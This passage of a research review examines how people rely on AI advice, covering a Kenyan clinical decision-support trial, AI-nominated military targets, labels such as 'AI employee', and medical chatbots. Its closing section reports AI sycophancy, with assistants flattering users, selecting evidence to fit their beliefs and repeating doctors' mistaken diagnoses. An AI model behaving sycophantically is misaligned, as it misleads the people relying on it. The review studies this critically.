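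The later figures amount to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Coaching may account for much of the improvement, but the software had also improved, and clinicians had had more time to get used to it. They also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group.

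The size of the benefit is uncertain. The physicians judged written records, so a system that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

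Treatment errors were also common after a green checkmark. When the last signal on the treatment plan was green, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. The colors were informative, but a clinician who stopped checking after seeing green would have missed many errors.

A randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), has since tested whether patients benefit. It compared 52 clinical officers who had AI Consult with 51 who did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that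 a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

AI Consult improved the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records, as judged by a panel of Kenyan family physicians. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the AI's messages as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases, so bad alerts don't explain most of the failures to follow the advice fully.

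Penda added no incentives to follow the advice during the trial, unlike in the earlier rollout. This may help explain the weak response, but the trial did not compare clinicians with and without coaching or test for alarm fatigue.

### Approving targets at speed

In military targeting, an AI can search huge amounts of data and nominate sites to attack, which a person then approves or rejects. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for this. Maven analyzes data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

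O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports for Newsweek that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds. The average isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can work in parallel and may have approved some targets before the war. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, or 21 people working around the clock for a day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small".

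More time would not solve every problem. If an old record wrongly lists a building as military, a reviewer who checks the nomination against that record will find no conflict. She needs newer or independent evidence to discover the mistake.

One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 dead, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes a similar account to Pentagon investigators. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes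 a person made the final decision.

Even if Maven nominated the school and a person approved it, that would not explain the approval. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewer could see how old the intelligence was, had time to check it, or simply trusted the nomination. The strike is therefore not evidence for or against any particular interface.

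Evidence that AI makes targeting safer is also lacking. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early US experiments with military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI. It found no sign that AI had reduced harm. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the kind or number of strikes.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent harm. One such feature could work like AI Consult, checking each proposed target against recent images and interrupting if it found signs of a school. Lewis thinks it is more important that someone assess the results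 afterward. The Swedish researchers followed women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. A military that does not investigate its strikes has no such count of its errors, so it cannot tell whether its AI is making them more or less common.

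## Calling the AI a tool, a teammate or an employee

People who review an AI's alerts, risk scores or proposed targets usually know what their organization calls the AI. A hospital can introduce the same sepsis model as a tool or as a colleague, and a company can give a drafting program a name, a job title and a manager. Researchers isolate the effect of a label by giving everyone the same work to review and varying what they say about its source.

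Many companies already use these labels. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks by themselves) on its organization or workflow charts.

### Checking the work of ALEX-3

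About a week after the survey, the researchers gave the same managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. Of the 857 who took part, 813 passed an attention check. Each manager read one of three accounts of who had drafted the documents:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
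- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart
- Alex, a human employee who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart

The main outcome was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of planted errors a manager flagged) with precision (the share of her flags that marked real errors):

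F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a manager makes 10 flags and correctly marks 7 of the 20 planted errors, her precision is 0.7, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 score is 0.47, which is close to the average in the experiment.

Across all managers, the label made almost no difference to how well they checked. The table compares the "AI employee" and "AI tool" labels for all managers and for those whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts.

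| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Companies with AI on charts: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 46% | +2.2 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
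| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Across all managers, none of the changes was statistically significant. The standard error for the change in F1 score implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

In companies with AI on their charts, the F1 score was 16% lower with the AI employee label. The human employee label produced no such drop, so the word "employee" alone does not explain it. The effect of the AI employee label differed significantly between companies with and without AI on their charts for the F1 score (p ≈ 0.03) and for requests for a second review (p ≈ 0.004). The evidence of a difference was weaker for the two measures of responsibility (p ≈ 0.06 and 0.07).

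It is unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and three characteristics used to balance the groups (field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI). It doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. However, Wiles and colleagues asked about charts before the experiment, and they had a reason to compare managers on this basis, since a manager is more likely to take the phrase "AI employee" seriously if her company uses it. They also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these produced the same pattern.

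However, if 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, only about 60 of them saw each label. The managers at these companies were also more likely than the others to be junior managers at large firms, and they differed in their use of AI. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an AI to a company's org chart would make its managers check less well.

Asking for a second review was often the right decision, so the increase in requests is not a sign of laziness. Nearly everyone asked for one when it was free. In the version that the table reports, managers who asked gained reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Most caught fewer than half. At companies with AI on their charts, managers' requests matched their performance better with the AI employee label than with the tool label, by about 17 percentage points.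 With the employee label, they checked less accurately but were more likely to get help when they needed it.

Press coverage made the results sound stronger. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that managers in the AI employee group found fewer errors and blamed the AI more, without mentioning that this applied only to some companies. It also reports that these managers worried 7% more about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their company would use it. In the experiment, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate or employee did worry more and trust less, but this correlation doesn't show that the label was the cause.

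*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's article for an MIT research initiative, correctly limits the 16% drop to the smaller group but calls it a drop in "monitoring intensity". The researchers measured accuracy, which can fall even if people look just as hard.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a simpler experiment, with a larger group for each comparison. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague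 and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark: colleague | Average distance: AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

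When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues describe the error as 22% larger, based on the difference after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 marks, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label had no significant effect, and a further analysis confirmed that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

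Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, proposes in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is "being strict, people read that as competence." In a statistical analysis of the harsh mark, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect.

One problem with this explanation is that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so someone who had left the harsh mark in place may have rated the grader more highly to justify that choice.

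The label's effect on harsh marks was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Monash Business School presents this as evidence that the teachers most likely to adopt AI are the least likely to challenge it, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

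Each teacher marked one exercise, and the list of correct answers made the error easy to find. A teacher marking an essay has less to check the suggested mark against, so she might defer to the AI more, or she might rely more on her own judgment.

### Attributing a mind to the AI

A label can also change how much of a mind people attribute to an AI. Psychologists divide perceived mind into agency, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and experience, the capacity to feel. In *What's in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) asked 505 US students to imagine an AI joining their team and described it as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Students who read "teammate" attributed more agency and more experience to it.

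This did not clearly make them more willing to work with the AI. Students who attributed more agency to it expected it to be more useful and were more willing to interact with it. In the researchers' statistical model, this effect raised willingness by 0.13 points, but the word "teammate" also lowered willingness by 0.35 points for reasons unrelated to attributing a mind. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word may make people feel threatened, though they did not test this. Harris-Watson also warns in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* that employees may feel devalued by their organization.

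The effect was weaker in an earlier experiment in the same paper, which compared "teammate" with "support" among 485 students. Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 on a seven-point scale when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The choice of word made no difference when the newcomer was human, probably because people assume that any colleague has a mind.

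Believing that an AI is a teammate is different from hearing someone call it one. Among 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, those who saw their AI as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it, and those who attributed more of a mind to it trusted it more. In a study of 217 people, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues found in *Working With AI* that people who saw the AI as a teammate also felt more team cohesion. People may come to see a system as a teammate because it has worked well for them, so an organization can't expect the same benefits from simply calling it one.

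Other descriptions also affect how much of a mind people attribute to an AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the word "companion" can change this. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, the Sentience Institute found that describing an AI as sentient had a larger effect than describing it as autonomous. This may matter for the choice between "employee" and "companion", since an employee's work implies autonomy more than feeling.

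It is unclear how any of this affects decisions. A doctor who thinks an AI can reason might follow its advice more readily, or she might argue with it as she would with a colleague. The students rated an AI after reading a description of it, so their ratings cannot show which is more likely.

### Who gets the blame

Wiles and colleagues base their explanation on accountability rather than on people attributing a mind to the AI. A manager who uses a tool regards the result as her own work, like a figure from a spreadsheet, and expects to check it. When an employee gives her a draft, she is supervising someone else's work and may expect the employee to answer for the mistakes. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But an AI can't answer for its mistakes, because nobody can discipline it or hold it legally liable.

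The experiment supports only part of this explanation. At companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label increased the share of responsibility that managers assigned to the AI by 5.5 percentage points, but the managers' F1 scores did not fall. Managers can evidently assign more responsibility to an AI without getting worse at checking its work.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite shift in blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants or approving loans that customers couldn't repay. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility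 on a 100-point scale and assigned 7 to 14 points more to the human when the other member was an AI rather than a second human.

Participants assigned more responsibility to a human paired with an AI than to one paired with a colleague, even when they imagined themselves as that human. In one study, they took 58.9 points of the responsibility when paired with an AI and 48.5 when paired with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. They argue that an AI has to work within limits set by people, so people hold the human responsible for the choices that remain. In the study that tested this explanation, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference. Another study found no sign that attributing a mind to the partner explained the difference.

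The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one and never described the AI as a tool. A manager could therefore blame ALEX-3 more than a tool but less than Alex. Managers as a whole assigned themselves an average of about 58% of the responsibility with ALEX-3 and 56% with Alex, which supports this only weakly because chance could easily explain the difference.

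The bank studies were also hypothetical and not preregistered. A real loan officer who might lose her job over a mistake has a stronger reason to blame the AI than someone moving a slider in a survey.

### Presenting the AI as having values

The way an AI is described can also make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people from India and the US wrote two short texts with suggestions from GPT-4o, on subjects such as a favorite food or a request for leave from work. Some first saw a chart of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as family, trust and religion. Everyone used the same writing assistant.

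Participants who saw no chart took an average of 36.4% of their text from the AI. Those who saw the chart right before writing took 23.8%, about a third less. In two other groups, people first answered the questions about their own values, and some of them then saw the two sets of answers side by side. These groups relied on the AI less than people who saw no chart, but not significantly less. The average reduction across all three groups was 20%.

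The pattern doesn't match the prediction of Gao and colleagues, who expected the side-by-side comparison to work best. Their main test also appears to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. And a text about a favorite food has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject more bad advice or just more advice of any kind. The finding is still relevant to recommendations that involve value judgments, such as when to release a defendant, because a chart of an AI's values would give the judge a reason to ask whether she shares them.

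### When designers find "teammate" useful

People who build AI systems often choose the word based on who will answer for the result. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for *To LLM, or Not to LLM*. The interviewees were generally comfortable with a language model as a tool, since a person reviewed its output and remained responsible. They hesitated when it became more like a teammate. One said that at that point "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore."

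They did find the idea of a teammate useful for brainstorming and early design work, where the model could suggest alternatives and nobody had to act on its first answer. Even then, they wanted a person to make the final judgment. Some teams made the model more like a tool by narrowing its task or adding review steps. Others abandoned a system that might have improved their work because they could not settle who was responsible for it.

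The word "teammate" partly described the role these designers gave the model, because it contributed to the reasoning instead of just producing drafts. Research on AI "teammates" in medicine has the same ambiguity. In the trial that compared first and second opinions from an AI, "teammate" in the title described what the system did. The results provide little evidence about whether doctors would have done better if the hospital had called the same system a colleague.

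### How labels compare with roles

None of these experiments varied both the label and the role, so they allow only a rough comparison of the sizes of the two effects. On average, the label barely changed how well managers found errors, and it changed teachers' marks by 0.3 points out of 10 in one of two situations. In the film-review experiments, people responded similarly to a second opinion whether it was attributed to a person or to another AI.

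Changes of role have sometimes had larger effects. In the house-price experiment, over-reliance fell by about 20 percentage points when evidence on every price replaced the prediction. But role changes also often had no significant effect on accuracy, and the tasks and measures differed too much to put all of these results on one scale.

In the grading experiment, teachers who were told the harsh mark came from a colleague still ended up an average of 1.4 marks from the fair one, although they knew which answers were correct. If the suggested mark caused all of that error, its effect was more than four times the additional effect of the AI label. But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair mark.

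A direct test would give doctors the same cases and either a recommender or an analyzer, described to half of each group as a tool and to the other half as a colleague. This could show whether the label matters more for one role than for the other. For example, a doctor might defer to a "colleague" that recommends a treatment but pay little attention to the label on a system that only lists evidence.

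## Advice through conversation with a chat assistant

A general chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no fixed role. The user assigns one with each message, often without meaning to. Suppose an emergency doctor has typed in the findings for a patient who may have sepsis.

| Her next message | Role it invites |
| --- | --- |
| "What could explain these findings?" | Analyzer |
| "Should I start antibiotics?" | Recommender |
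| "What speaks against dehydration?" | Devil's advocate |
| "It's dehydration, isn't it?" | Supporter of her current view |

Few designers would deliberately build a system for the last of these roles. An assistant that just agrees with the doctor will give her the reasons for dehydration and leave out the reasons for sepsis, even if it analyzed the case impartially one message earlier.

The doctor also controls what information the AI receives. A sepsis model inside the hospital's records system receives the lactate result automatically, but a separate chat assistant has only what she types. If she leaves out a recent operation because she thinks it is irrelevant, the assistant can consider it only if it asks about recent surgery.

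Patients have the same problem and less medical knowledge to help them solve it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. In its example, a person writes only "I feel dizzy". The best response is a specific question, perhaps with a brief safety warning, because a long answer that mixes home care, emergency advice and questions makes it hard for the person to see what to do next.

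### What doctors get from a chatbot

In a trial in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use ChatGPT, running GPT-4. Physicians with ChatGPT had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

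The 92% came from researchers entering each complete case and its questions with a prompt they had refined for the purpose. Physicians typed whatever they thought useful, and nine of the 25 with the chatbot had used it at most once before. Differences in prompt quality may therefore explain part of the gap. Physicians might also have stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The customized GPT-4 in the Everett trial was a response to this result, and it improved physicians' scores.

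Chatbots have helped more with some other tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases about managing patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may explain some of the difference in scores.

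A trial with a newer model found a larger benefit, but clinicians using the model were still much less accurate than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, could list up to three diagnoses for each complex case. Their answers included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

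Poor prompting can't explain this gap, because the clinicians did not chat with GPT-5. They gave an answer, read a suggestion the researchers had generated in advance, and could then revise. Clinicians corrected only 85 of the 178 initial answers that were wrong when GPT-5 was right. They changed just one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one, though GPT-5 was probably right in most of those cases too.

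As in the Everett trial, clinicians who knew they could revise may have put less effort into their first answers. Only 25.4% of those answers included the correct diagnosis, so the comparison between groups is the better measure of the benefit.

Better prompts alone are therefore unlikely to close the gap. Training might help more. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the training. Even when physicians only have to read a good model's answer, it does not reliably help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy compared with working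 without AI.

### What the public gets from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,298 UK adults. They collected the data from August to October 2024 and published the study in 2026. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache during an evening out. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models from 2024. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

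| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named by the model when given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed in the participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition compared with chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Chatbot users chose the right action in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone chose it in 56.3%.

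On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 were lost afterward. The first loss came partly from participants' incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of these the participant added more later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

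The options participants had to choose from help explain the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than chance. They also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which accounts for some of the drop because a shorter list is less likely to contain a correct condition.

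The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A person who receives the second answer can't know that a slightly different message would have produced the first.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients listed a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results in each situation did not predict real people's results. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

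No one seems to have repeated this experiment with the newest models and real participants. The closest recent evidence is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which tested the health feature OpenAI launched that January. The feature recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours for care in more than half of the emergencies, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). When the case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases were much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

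An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the test did not reflect normal use, because ChatGPT Health is meant to ask follow-up questions over several messages. This is a fair objection to a test based on single prompts, but people in the UK study could send as many messages as they liked and many still left out important facts, so follow-up questions help only if they elicit those facts.

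### Chat or dashboard

In workplaces, the alternative to a chat assistant is often a dashboard, a screen of charts and tables that the user can filter. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Both interfaces used the same invented factory data. The chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, could retrieve machine readings, alarms and maintenance records. Each manager used one interface for three increasingly difficult tasks, starting with finding the day with the lowest energy consumption.

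| Task | Accuracy: chat | Accuracy: dashboard | Seconds: chat | Seconds: dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Chat was significantly faster on the easy task, but not on the others. Accuracy did not differ significantly overall. On the easy task, the main analysis suggests that chat improved accuracy, but another analysis in the same paper found no significant difference. Managers found chat less demanding, though this advantage also shrank on the harder tasks.

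Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chat assistant makes it easy to find one fact, while a dashboard makes it easier to compare many facts because they all stay visible. In a long conversation, earlier results scroll out of sight and the user has to remember them. Practice is another possible explanation that the experiment can't rule out, since the hard task always came last, after dashboard users had learned to use the dashboard.

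Chat users were no more willing than dashboard users to base a decision only on the interface's output. They were more willing to rely on it if they could check the answer with another tool. A combined design could let people ask a question in words and then see the answer on the chart it came from.

### Summaries and discussion

An assistant can also help people organize information without giving an opinion. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) built one that summarizes the user's own notes. In their main experiment, 54 people chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time, at a small cost for each. Some could request "gist" summaries of the overall meaning, and others could request "verbatim" summaries that preserved the details. After each summary, the assistant asked about the person's priorities or what they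 still needed to know.

People whose assistant gave gist or verbatim summaries chose the better option significantly more often than people without the assistant, especially when important facts appeared in random order. When the order was random, gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones. People with the assistant also uncovered more facts, which may explain part of the improvement.

Gist summaries did not significantly improve people's chances of stopping their search at the right time compared with verbatim summaries, though the researchers had expected them to help. The share who stopped within the best range was 44.4% with gist summaries and 41.7% with verbatim ones. The study used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A stronger model might not change the results much, because restating notes requires little medical or financial knowledge.

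In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2025), Shuai Ma and colleagues designed a system for discussing disagreements between a person and an AI. Each judges the case as a whole and its separate aspects, which in the experiment on graduate admissions were aspects of a student's application. The system shows where their judgments differ, they discuss those points, and either can revise its judgment. A language model conducts the discussion, but the AI's predictions come from a separate model trained for the task.

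Discussing a recommendation with an AI lets people disagree with part of it instead of having to accept or reject the whole. For example, an admissions officer may agree with the AI about an applicant's grades but think it gives too little weight to research experience. In an exploratory evaluation, people who deliberated with an AI relied on it more appropriately and made better decisions than people who used a conventional AI assistant that explained its predictions. However, an AI that can revise its judgment has to respond to good arguments without giving in when someone merely insists.

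### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In this report's terms, a sycophantic model takes the wrong role, acting as a supporter when the user wants an analyzer or an independent second opinion. One example is GPT-4o repeating doctors' mistaken diagnoses.

A sycophantic answer need not contain anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the problem as biased selection of evidence, in which the AI picks examples that fit the user's belief. Suppose an honest assistant supports a doctor's diagnosis in 80% of cases when she is right and 40% when she is wrong. Its support doubles the odds that she is right:

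0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2

If she was 50% sure, she should now be 67% sure. Now suppose a sycophantic assistant replaces half of its objections with support. It supports her in 90% of cases when she is right and 70% when she is wrong, so its support should raise her confidence only to 56%:

0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.29

She will be overconfident if she thinks the assistant is honest. If she knows its habits, she can discount its praise, but she still loses half of the objections that could have corrected her.

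*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which people tried to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. People who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds. Those who saw random examples of the true rule were more likely to find it, because the examples sometimes contradicted their guesses.

Evidence from a wider range of decisions is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share and how a stock would perform. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without AI, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

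The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the assistant to push people further apart.

With the more sycophantic assistant, the 29-point bias grew to 59 points and people's choices converged less, but they were not significantly further apart than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, like the doctor who knows her assistant's habits. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, which fits this explanation.

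When a question had a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. But there is no correct amount of money to share with a stranger, so moving closer together on that question is not necessarily an improvement, and people may have moved toward the model's preferences. The decisions also had little to do with participants' own lives, so people may have given up their first leanings easily.

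People may be harder to persuade when they are defending something they did. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o, which treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the research, people who talked to the sycophantic version were less willing to repair a past conflict. Because neither group got impartial advice or worked without AI, the result doesn't show whether the sycophantic version made people less willing, the other version made them more willing, or both.

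### Treating the assistant as an authority

Some users ask an assistant to make their decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used automated analysis to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values.

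In one pattern, users treated Claude as a superior. They called it "Master" or "guru", asked permission for basic decisions and wrote that it knew better than they did. These exchanges covered daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety. In a second pattern, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

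Severe cases of each kind of distortion occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though they were more common in personal matters such as relationships. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did afterward. Deferring is not harmful in itself; a patient who follows good medical advice, for example, is still acting on her own values.

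Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable. The settings may explain the difference. Someone choosing an investment in an experiment wants to get it right, while someone upset about a relationship may want reassurance or a decision. Thumbs-up ratings also come only from users who choose to give them.

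### What developers say an assistant should do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to protect users' independent thinking by offering balanced perspectives, being wary of promoting its own views and respecting people's right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also tells Claude not to flatter people.

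OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question, and the assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should give honest feedback instead of praise.

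Both documents reject the role of supporter, but they still allow the assistant to give recommendations as well as analysis, such as when a doctor asks whether to start antibiotics. Encouraging independent thinking may also make decisions less accurate, since the clinicians who rejected GPT-5's correct diagnoses were thinking independently.

Measured behavior has not always matched these aims. In April 2025, two months after the rule against sycophancy appeared in the Model Spec, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Conlon and Schwardmann later sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that they were, on average, about as sycophantic as the ordinary assistant in their experiment. They found no sign that sycophancy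 was increasing over time.

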